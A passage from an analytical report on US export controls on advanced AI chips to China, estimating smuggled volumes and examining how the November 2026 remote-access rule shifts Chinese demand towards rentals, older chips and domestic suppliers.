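Those risks grew in November 2026, when Nvidia set up an export control committee and, according to the *New York Post*, asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Stopping shipments means Nvidia doesn't have to distinguish honest customers from false ones in those countries, but it also cuts off supply to the honest ones.

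## How many chips are smuggled, and whether enforcement reduces the number

A crackdown on chip smuggling works only if fewer chips reach China. Higher prices do not prove that this has happened, because growing demand also raises them. Measuring the change requires a count of smuggled chips, which customs records do not provide because smugglers do not declare them.

Public records capture very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the flow. American prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme alone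 sent $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks. Researchers therefore use the known cases to estimate how many remain undetected.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It covers cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips were diverted or went missing, and excludes attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together about nine-tenths of the total. Prosecutors have not charged anyone in the Megaspeed case.

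To allow for undiscovered smuggling, the estimate uses a detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that eventually comes to light. If 280,000 alleged units are 10 percent of the total, the total is 2.8 million. At 25 percent it is about 1.1 million, and at 80 percent it is 350,000. Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent and a range that starts at 10 percent. Its main text gives the upper end of the range as 80 percent, but a note gives it as 60 percent, which would make the total about 470,000.

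The 25 percent figure is inferred by analogy from estimates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI considers these closer to chip diversion than drug smuggling is, because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier sales. The true rate may be lower. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that evasion is probably more common than suspected, because people underestimate the range of tactics and how smugglers combine them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also reports that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

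The chance of capture in the break-even formula covers only goods that officials seize in transit. Most chips in the database are thought to have arrived, so a detection rate of 25 percent does not mean that smugglers lose a quarter of their servers. A smuggler whose sales are discovered two years after delivery may go to prison, but he does not have to replace the servers.

Dividing 282,000 by the detection rate gives well over a million, yet Epoch AI's median from this method is about 530,000. Its other discounts explain the difference. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips did. It then takes off about 20 percent for false or exaggerated allegations. Using the middle of each range gives roughly this:

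| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All allegations | 282,000 |
| Three-quarters of Supermicro's, half of Megaspeed's, all others | 191,000 |
| Less 20 percent for inaccurate allegations | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 24.5 percent | 625,000 |

The result is somewhat above 530,000, partly because Epoch AI also allows for doubt about whether the chips in the smaller cases arrived. If none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, the same calculation gives about 440,000. The unresolved Megaspeed case alone can change the estimate by almost 200,000.

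### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI also estimates the total from sales inside China, by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, give a total of 117,000 chips. It also assumes that about 82 percent of the trade passes through sellers that reporters could find, which raises the estimate to about 143,000.

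Both ranges come from Grunewald and Fist. The number of sellers is based on a *Wall Street Journal* report of about 70 distributors, 25 of whom its reporters contacted, and on the two researchers' searches of Chinese websites. The evidence for sales per seller is much weaker. News reports suggested that sellers averaged only about 200 chips a year, and 75 sellers of that size would deliver 15,000 chips, not 117,000. The rest of the estimate depends on how many sellers handle large orders, like the ones for 2,400 and 4,800 chips that journalists found.

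Online listings provide some support for the larger figure. The researchers found 132 listings for restricted servers and cards, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But only some sellers stated their stock, and some listings were probably fake.

For 2024 and 2025 combined, the estimate based on counting sellers has a median of 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion cases, but its combined median of 660,000 is closer to the seller-based estimate. It simulates each method many times and averages the results, and because both methods sometimes produce very large totals, averaging raises the combined median.

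Averaging also narrows the combined 90 percent interval, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million, which is justified only if the two methods have different errors. But the interval is probably too narrow, because five cases appear in both lists and the $1 billion of chips that the *Financial Times* traced in 2025 may include Supermicro's.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, excluding chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The upper end of the range is more than half.

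### Three estimates with common roots

Grunewald and Fist put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI dates that article to April 2025, but it already takes account of the Supermicro charges of March 2026. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI compares them:

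| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total is slightly too high even if the estimates it uses are right, because it counts all 140,000 chips for 2024 as H100s. In the CNAS model, about a third of those chips are assumed to be older A100s, which are much less powerful.

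The three estimates are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure and runs a similar simulation. Epoch AI takes its assumptions about sellers from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If the reporters mostly met unusually large sellers, all three totals are too high.

These estimates could also all be too low. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers in 2024 were using real cloud companies as fronts on a large scale, alongside the small resellers. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are right, it was such a front and alone could have moved 50,000 chips.

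ChinaTalk's estimate of demand is only a weak check on the number of smuggled chips. In a companion article, it estimated that China's AI industry needs about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, almost the same as its count of supply. But smuggled chips are only a sixth of that supply. If there were twice as many, the total would be about 3.3 million, still well within the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million that ChinaTalk considers plausible.

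### Why smuggling grew

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after Washington tightened its rules in October 2023. About a week after the new rules, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of restricted chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites industry sources who said that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Later that year, The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported order, those eight networks alone would have handled at least 16,000 chips.

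Chinese firms had little reason to buy smuggled chips before October 2023, because until then they could lawfully buy the A800 and H800, which were only 10 to 30 percent less capable than the chips sold elsewhere. Short supply may also have limited smuggling, since the H100 had gone on sale only that March and few had been made.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, but its estimate of the number of chips rose by only two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. The rest of the increase came from newer models such as the B200, which has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100. Smugglers would therefore have delivered far more computing power even if they had shipped the same number of chips.

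Even the two-thirds figure is uncertain. Fewer reports in 2025 mentioned the number of sellers, so Epoch AI widened its range to between 20 and 200, which leaves open whether the market grew or shrank. For its quarterly figures for 2024, Epoch AI assumed that smuggling followed H100 production with a one-quarter delay, so those figures can't be used to test whether a particular arrest or rule reduced smuggling.

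Trade figures also show growth, but not what caused it. Malaysia's imports of advanced graphics chips rose by more than 3,400 percent in early 2025, according to Quartz. Some of those chips may have gone on to China, while others went into Malaysian data centres, which Chinese customers could lawfully rent at the time.

Estimates based on known cases also tend to rise when enforcement improves, which is a flaw when they are used to judge enforcement. News of the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 chips, although the number actually smuggled had not changed. If the true flow stayed at 500,000 chips a year while the authorities went from detecting 20 percent of it to detecting 40 percent, the number of chips in known cases would double from 100,000 to 200,000. A researcher who assumed a detection rate of 25 percent throughout would report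 that smuggling had doubled from 400,000 to 800,000.

### What a fair comparison would need

Whether the ban keeps chips out of China depends on how many chips Chinese firms would have imported without it. The orders for more than two million H200s in December 2025 are a rough guide. An H200 is about one H100-equivalent, so the orders were more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2025. Imports might have been lower than the orders, because buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need and Beijing might have limited imports anyway. But even half the quantity ordered would be twice the smuggling estimate, so the ban has probably kept out many more chips than smugglers have brought in.

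Smuggling can still replace much of the supply that a particular ban blocks. By Epoch AI's figures, China's legal H20 imports averaged at least 44,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. The smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* traced during the three months of the H20 restriction come to about the same amount, though some would have been smuggled anyway.

Measuring whether enforcement reduces smuggling would require comparing two periods with the same rules, similar Chinese demand and similar chip output, but different levels of enforcement. No two such periods exist, because Washington changed its rules every year from 2022 and chip output kept growing. Delays in detection make measurement harder still. In October 2026, prosecutors charged Earthmade's owner over sales made in 2023 and 2024, so a count based on court cases will understate smuggling in 2026 for at least a couple of years.

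Inspecting a random sample of exported chips would be a far better way to estimate smuggling than counting publicized cases. If inspectors picked 1,000 exported chips at random and could not find 30 of them, they could be 95 percent confident that between about 2 and 4 percent of all exported chips were missing. They would not have to guess what share of smuggling gets detected, although a missing chip is not necessarily in China.

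*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes two techniques that could support such a survey within about a year. One measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers in known places, which gives the maximum distance between them, but it works poorly for chips in transit or in a warehouse. The other requires owners to send back particular chips at short notice. Ordinary inspections are easier to fool, as the replicas in the Supermicro case showed. In July 2026, BIS was still short of money and using outdated technology.

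### Signs from 2026

There seems to be no published count for 2026. The best reason to expect a smaller flow is the loss of large channels, which Epoch AI mentioned in April as a possible cause of a decline. On its figures, Supermicro's channel supplied 11 to 21 percent of everything smuggled through 2025. If the channel kept delivering until shortly before the arrests, which is not certain, and no other smugglers replaced it, its loss would have raised the price by about 25 to 60 percent, assuming a demand elasticity of −0.5. The price of a B300 server rose by about 75 percent between late 2025 and April 2026, so the loss of this channel could explain a good part of the increase but probably not all of it.

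Megaspeed fits the timing less well, since Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025, months before prices took off.

Tom's Hardware reported that by June buyers were bidding up old A100 servers and converting gaming cards for AI work. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) quotes a reseller in Shenzhen who said in early December that B300 servers had "long been out of stock" through his channels and that the best he could offer was an H200, H100 or A100. These reports point to a shortage, but buyers can want more than sellers have even while deliveries are growing.

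B300s were also scarce in legal markets. New orders faced waits of 26 to 40 weeks, according to a Taiwanese newspaper report cited in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). Some of the shortage in Shenzhen may therefore reflect Nvidia's production limits rather than U.S. enforcement.

Delivery times for smuggled chips in China changed little. Grunewald and Fist found that the chips took weeks to arrive in 2024, when they cost little more than in the United States. The purchase contract from September 2026 promised delivery in four to eight weeks, and in December resellers spoke of several weeks or longer. When sellers can charge what they like, a shortage mostly raises prices, and higher prices drive away enough buyers to keep waits short. Steady delivery times are therefore poor evidence that the supply of smuggled chips did not fall.

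The November 2026 rule may at first have made servers easier for smugglers to find. Stan reports that thousands of B300s went up for resale after the announcement, and Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs analyst who linked the sales to Southeast Asian operators reducing their exposure. Smugglers who buy a used server already in the region don't need a new shipment from the factory. Honest buyers elsewhere may have taken most of the servers, and nobody has reported how many went to China.

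The evidence from 2026 shows that smuggled chips became much more expensive, but does not establish that fewer arrived. A decline in the spring is plausible, given the loss of Supermicro's channel. Traders were still offering B300s in Shenzhen in late November, so the trade had not stopped.

Nvidia's halt to server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries may be a clearer test of whether enforcement reduces smuggling, because it cuts supply at the source. One trader quoted by Hindustan Times expected current stocks to last two or three months, after which bringing more into China would be very hard. He has an interest in making buyers hurry, but if he is right, B300 servers should be difficult to find in China by about February 2027, even for buyers willing to pay $3 million.

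## Where supply and demand move when a route is closed

If B300 servers do become hard to find in China, the firms that wanted them will look for something else. Some will rent older chips or buy Huawei's, and some smugglers will order servers through Japan instead of Malaysia. Economists call this displacement: closing one route moves supply or demand to another. A simple ratio measures it:

displacement = extra supply from other sources / supply the control blocked

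Suppose a control blocks 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, and other sources then supply 60,000 more than they otherwise would have. Displacement is 60 percent, and buyers end up 40,000 short. If displacement were 100 percent, buyers would get as many chips as before, though perhaps at a higher price.

The first result to test for is partial displacement, where only some of the demand moves to other sources. Buyers used the blocked route because it was cheaper or better, so when it closes, some make do with less computing power. Others want it badly enough to accept a worse or more expensive source.

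Counting supply that would have come anyway overstates displacement. Huawei would probably have sold more chips in 2026 than in 2025 under any American rules, so only the additional sales that the rules caused count as displacement. Looking at individual firms can also overstate it. If a start-up loses the chips it rented in Malaysia and outbids a university for a server in Guizhou, the start-up has replaced its whole loss, but the university goes without the server and China as a whole has not replaced the lost chips.

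The H20 restriction of 2025 shows how much estimates of displacement depend on assumptions. The smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* traced during the restriction roughly equalled the lawful imports that Washington had blocked. Displacement was therefore about 100 percent if the newspaper found all the smuggled chips and none would have come in without the restriction. If half would have come in anyway, displacement was about 50 percent. If that is true but the newspaper missed as many chips as it found, displacement was about 100 percent.

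### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Before November 2026, American law required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia and Singapore were not among the 40. ByteDance would have needed a licence to buy B300s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Singaporean cloud company could buy them without one and rent them to ByteDance, because BIS treated the rental as a service, not an export. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* cites a *Financial Times* report that Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, was planning such a lease to ByteDance.

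Some of these rentals may have been illegal all along. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS now says an older control already covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the capacity or used more than half of it remotely. The bureau is encouraging these operators to report themselves. The control was less likely to cover a data centre with many tenants than one built for a single Chinese customer.

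The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that Chinese firms dominated this rental market. A Goldman Sachs analyst cited by Freedom Bunker estimated that AI work linked to China accounted for 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts, or 15 to 25 percent of the region's data-centre demand. At roughly 12 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, that is enough power for 330,000 to 500,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggling total about 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025. Renting seems to have given Chinese firms about as many chips as smuggling did, but the comparison is rough because some of the rented chips may be weaker models and some may serve customers in Southeast Asia.

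Nvidia's accounts are a poor measure of this market's size. The company booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 percent from the year before, but it records some of its Taiwanese and Chinese sales there too.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Its stated aim, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI (Super Intelligence) is the administration's term for advanced AI.

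The rule has two main parts, which press accounts often treat as one. The first applies worldwide and requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) (National Law Review, 2026). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from more than twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, and to their foreign subsidiaries.

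The threshold of twelve million units equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those chips would fill 94 servers. A B200 has at least two and a half times the power of an H100. If a B300 does too, the threshold equals at most 300 B300s, while training a frontier model takes thousands. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to catch almost any AI data centre.

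Operators that were already renting out more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, which Legal 500 takes to mean it is willing to grant some. The rule leaves open what BIS will consider and what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence by the deadline.

The other part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The only customers exempt are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Their suppliers must instead report each month what they shipped and to whom.

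The remote-access control also has an exemption for computing power used only to run commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for each user. It could help ByteDance, whose TikTok feed is such a system, but it doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or video. Katten advises operators to confirm the exemption before relying on it because, according to the rule's preamble, these services will need a licence after 90 days. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve them.

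### Ways round the rule

BIS tried to anticipate displacement. The control still applies if a Chinese company rents through a middleman, or if a foreign company uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. An operator that takes on a large Chinese tenant after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes the supplier knew about a forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

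Because the remote-access control is worldwide, a Chinese firm gains little by moving its rental from Malaysia to Europe. It could apparently split the work by renting 700 H100s from each of several operators, as long as their data centres are unconnected, because the rule counts data centres that share workloads as one. That would be enough to run finished models, since a single request needs only a few chips. Training a large model is much harder to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

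A Chinese start-up might also move its headquarters to Singapore. Whether that would work depends on how BIS defines a Chinese company. Katten and National Law Review describe a test based on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as covering companies that people or firms in China own or control.

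Smugglers have more alternatives than renters do. The list of countries that need licences has grown only from about 40 to about 45, so a front company can place its order in a country that isn't on it. Zhang, the broker in *Caijing*'s account, had already brought two B300 servers to China from Japan. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List.

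Operators in the region that lose their Chinese tenants may also sell servers to smugglers. Nvidia now requires companies in the region that want to become official cloud partners to install software that tracks where their chips are, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). Enrolling does not automatically share the chips' location with Nvidia or the American government, so the software is less useful against an operator that wants to hide a sale.

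### Nvidia stops shipping to four countries

In late November, Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. They did not know whether the halt was temporary. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls it a temporary suspension.

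The halt appears to go further than the law, which lets suppliers apply for licences and exempts American companies in those countries. One reason may be confusion about how to comply. An executive at a cloud provider told the *Financial Times* that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply as the 90 days ran out. Stan reports that the Malaysian government told 117 approved data-centre projects to follow the rule.

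Some bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani's project also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal. If the data centre is never built, Chinese firms cannot rent its capacity, so the effect on them may outlast the halt.

Nvidia may be able to replace nearly all the sales it loses when a route is closed. New B300 orders already faced long delays, so other customers are waiting for any server that cannot go to Malaysia. As long as demand elsewhere exceeds supply, a control can therefore deprive Chinese firms of a great deal of computing power while costing the American seller little.

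### Two prices for the same chip

After the rule came out, the price of renting B300 chips rose in China and fell elsewhere. In China, a reseller said rents had gone up nearly 10 percent since mid-November, while server prices stayed at around 22 million yuan. Outside China, an index from the New York start-up Liquid Compute fell from $7.72 an hour per chip at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that data centres with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to Americans.

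One control can lower rents outside China and raise them inside it because it splits the market in two. Until November, a Chinese firm and an American firm could bid for the same chip in Malaysia. Suppose the number of chips in each market is fixed and the price elasticity of demand is −0.5 in both. If Chinese tenants using 5 percent of the capacity outside China leave, rents there have to fall about 10 percent before other customers take up that capacity. If those tenants then increase demand in China's smaller market by 10 percent, rents there have to rise about 20 percent before enough other customers drop out.

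Ordinarily, traders would buy chips where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive until the prices met. Export controls make that illegal, so the gap can last, and whoever smuggles a chip across the border earns the difference. Freedom Bunker puts the gap at $225,000 to $280,000 per chip and estimates that moving one in ten of the stranded chips to China would bring in $6 billion to $11 billion before costs. That is about 27,000 to 39,000 chips. The estimate is too high because it is based on selling them all at today's price. If smugglers now bring in 280,000 chips a year, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, another 33,000 would lower the price by about a fifth at a demand elasticity of −0.5.

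A few weeks of prices show very little about the rule's effect. The Liquid Compute index rose for a year from $4.55, then began falling in October, before BIS announced anything. More than half of the period between the two readings also came before the announcement. Freedom Bunker and others treat the index as a measure of American rents, but Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 companies, many of which operate in Asia and the Pacific. Even after the fall, the rent was 58 percent higher than a year earlier.

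Other reports differ on the size of the fall. Freedom Bunker relays a report from The Information that multi-year rents for some advanced chips dropped 30 to 40 percent within weeks, and another that SpaceX cut its rates for small B200 and B300 clusters by about 28 percent. But according to the same post, none of the rental indices on Bloomberg's terminal had fallen. All of this would be consistent with discounts from a few operators that had just lost their main tenant.

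The sellers' explanations are better evidence that the rule had some effect. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that Jack Duhamel, who runs the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the increase in chips for sale was directly linked to the rule, and that one seller had named the restrictions as the reason. The offers involved thousands of B300s, though neither CNBC nor Bloomberg identified any buyers.

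Most of the effect may still be to come, because existing operators can keep serving Chinese customers until mid-February. Comparing rents for the same chip in Malaysia and Europe from October 2026 to spring 2027 would help test whether the rule lowers rents. If it does, rents should fall more in Malaysia than in Europe, at least until operators find new tenants.

Chinese developers' schedules also suggest that displacement was incomplete. Z.ai had fallen behind with its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that losing its overseas chips could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. If Moonshot did all its training abroad and was limited only by computing power, a cycle twice as long would mean it expected to replace at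 most half of the lost capacity. Both assumptions are probably too simple, and Moonshot was only warning of a possible delay.

### Older chips and gaming cards

Older Nvidia chips are the quickest substitute for new ones. The H100s and A100s that resellers in Shenzhen were offering in December run the same software as a B300, so a customer can switch without rewriting code. But most were already in use in Chinese data centres. When one firm buys them from another, the price goes up and China's total computing power stays the same. Older chips add to the total only if they had been idle, or if owners keep them running longer than they otherwise would have.

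Gaming and workstation cards can add to the supply of computing power for AI, because firms take them from uses unrelated to AI. Chinese companies had begun to train models on desktop cards, according to Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026). These cards have less memory than server chips and much slower connections between them. This matters little for a small model that fits on one card, but a great deal for a large model spread over thousands. Displacement towards these cards may therefore be high for running small models and close to zero for training frontier models, a difference that a single percentage for all computing power would hide.

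The H200 would be a much better substitute, and Washington allows some sales of it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200's TPP is about 16,000. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by July ZTE had joined Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the companies with American permission to buy the chip, though Beijing had the final say.

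### Chinese chips

Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025 and Nvidia supplied 55 percent, according to Mills. Nvidia's share had been about 95 percent in 2022. Huawei is the best known of the Chinese suppliers, which also include Cambricon, Tencent-backed Enflame, and Alibaba's T-Head.

These shares are a poor measure of how many chips China makes. Suppose Chinese firms sell 10 chips and Nvidia sells 90. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to 14 and Chinese firms still sell 10, the Chinese share rises from 10 to 42 percent. Chinese output did grow over these years, so the change in share reflects both that growth and the loss of Nvidia's sales. Shares can also hide differences in quality if they count a weak chip the same as a powerful one, and they may leave out smuggled hardware.

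Purchasing plans for 2027 show more clearly how demand responded to the November rule. One of Reuters' sources said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips that year. Two others said it was considering moving up to half of its budget for renting and buying Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost access to Nvidia altogether. Huawei would remain its largest domestic supplier, and Enflame might get more orders. Alibaba, whose overseas Nvidia budget is larger than Tencent's, plans to spend more on T-Head's chips. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

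None of the three had decided how much to move, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. They also expected to spend less in total. Three sources said AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would slow, and one said Tencent's overall spending would fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. These companies would have less reason to cut back if Chinese chips could fully replace what the rule blocked, though the cuts may have other causes too.

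A buyer that moves half its spending to other chips may also replace less than half of the computing power. Suppose Tencent shifts 15 billion of its 30 billion yuan to Chinese chips that provide 70 percent as much computing power per yuan, and cannot spend the rest. If enough of those chips are available, it replaces only 35 percent of the computing power.

Reuters' sources said that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. Semafor reported that some of China's largest technology firms had been scrambling for Huawei's chips as early as April. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an extra order from Tencent only takes chips from another customer. Displacement could then be 35 percent for Tencent but zero for China as a whole.

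The November rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to get chips made abroad. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are data-centre chips, which need a licence. Manufacturers used to have several ways to show that a design was not a data-centre chip. For Chinese designers, the rule removes two of these and narrows others, according to National Law Review. It also requires a licence anywhere in the world for advanced data-centre chips from a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this also affects designers in friendly countries such as Israel.

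Reuters reported in November that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Those processes are more than a decade old, and chips made with them cannot come close to a B300's performance. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has also had limited room to expand its output, partly because of controls on the machines it needs. One rule therefore gave Chinese firms more reason to buy domestic chips while leaving domestic designers with fewer places to make them.

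### What Washington blocked and what Beijing blocked

Part of the demand for Chinese chips comes from Beijing's own restrictions. The two governments closed different routes, and sometimes the same route at different times:

| Route | Closed by Washington | Closed by Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | April to July 2025 | from about August 2025 |
| H200 | before January 2026; afterwards open under licence | mostly closed from January 2026, with some exceptions |
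| B300 | since its launch | not tested |
| RTX 5090D V2 gaming card | open | May 2026 |
| Large rentals abroad | November 2026, unless licensed | open |
| Advanced manufacturing abroad for Chinese designers | tightened in November 2026 | open |

The H200 probably accounts for the largest part of Beijing's effect. Washington's approvals may have covered as many as a million chips, while Beijing was reportedly ready to admit fewer than 200,000. The difference of 800,000 chips is larger than the 330,000 to 500,000 that Chinese firms may have been renting in Southeast Asia, although a B300 is far more powerful than an H200. Some of the 800,000 could also have gone to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Even so, Beijing may have done as much as Washington in 2026 to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

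Nvidia lost market share in 2025 because Washington's controls and then Beijing's block on the H20 cut its sales. Both happened in the same year, so annual market share figures don't show how much each contributed.

The budget revisions for 2027 are easier to attribute to the November rule, because they came within weeks of it and Reuters' sources linked the two. But Beijing had already been urging these companies for more than a year to buy Chinese chips. Without that pressure, they could have responded to the rule by ordering more H200s.

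### Do controls build up a rival industry?

Jensen Huang, who returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November, argues that broad restrictions push other countries to develop their own technology and cost American companies the revenue that funds their research. Mills quotes him as wanting controls to be "extremely selective". Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but that does not make his argument wrong.

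According to this argument, a Chinese firm has little reason to try an inferior product with unfamiliar software while it can still buy Nvidia's chips. Once it can't, Huawei and Enflame gain customers who report faults, write software and pay for the next design. Engineers who have moved their code to Huawei's chips may not move it back. If they don't, the United States permanently loses the market in return for a delay that may last only a few years.

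Investors seem to agree that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Enflame's shares rose 20 percent after Reuters reported the budget plans, according to Mint's *China's AI race*. But share prices reflect expected profits, which can rise without any increase in output when customers cannot buy chips elsewhere.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have backed the industry anyway. It set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, before Washington's first broad chip controls in 2022. It recently rejected the H20 and most of the H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy. Even if selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them, Beijing's refusal has removed that option.

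The reply is convincing about 2026 but less convincing about earlier years. In 2022, Nvidia had nearly the whole Chinese market, and Beijing was not stopping its companies from buying. The controls may have persuaded Chinese officials that American supply was unreliable. If so, Beijing's later import restrictions are partly a result of Washington's policy. Nobody can observe what Beijing would have done if the United States had never restricted chip exports.

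Manufacturing limits are a stronger objection to Huang's argument, at least for now. Extra demand increases output only if factories have spare capacity. When Chinese factories are at full capacity, as Reuters' sources describe, blocking Nvidia's chips mainly raises prices and lengthens queues for domestic ones. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule that "it sets everyone back in China".

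The price of smuggled servers also suggests that, four years after the first controls, domestic chips have replaced only part of what China lost, especially for training. If Huawei's chips were close substitutes and easy to get, few firms would consider paying two and a half times the American price, or more, for a B300. The premium could shrink quickly if Chinese factories expand or if developers learn to train large models on Huawei's hardware.

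Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because profits from scarce chips can pay for new factories and better designs. If money is the main limit on production, chip controls speed up the industry by giving it customers and profits, but if factories cannot buy the machines they need, the extra profits will take much longer to turn into chips.

Buyers' expectations also affect where demand moves. President Trump suggested in November that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China within two to three years, according to Freedom Bunker. A firm that believes him has less reason to spend those years moving its software to Huawei's chips than one that expects the controls to last. If Blackwell does become available and Beijing allows it in, orders from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will show how much of their move to Chinese chips was permanent.

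## Crackdowns on chipmaking tools and minerals

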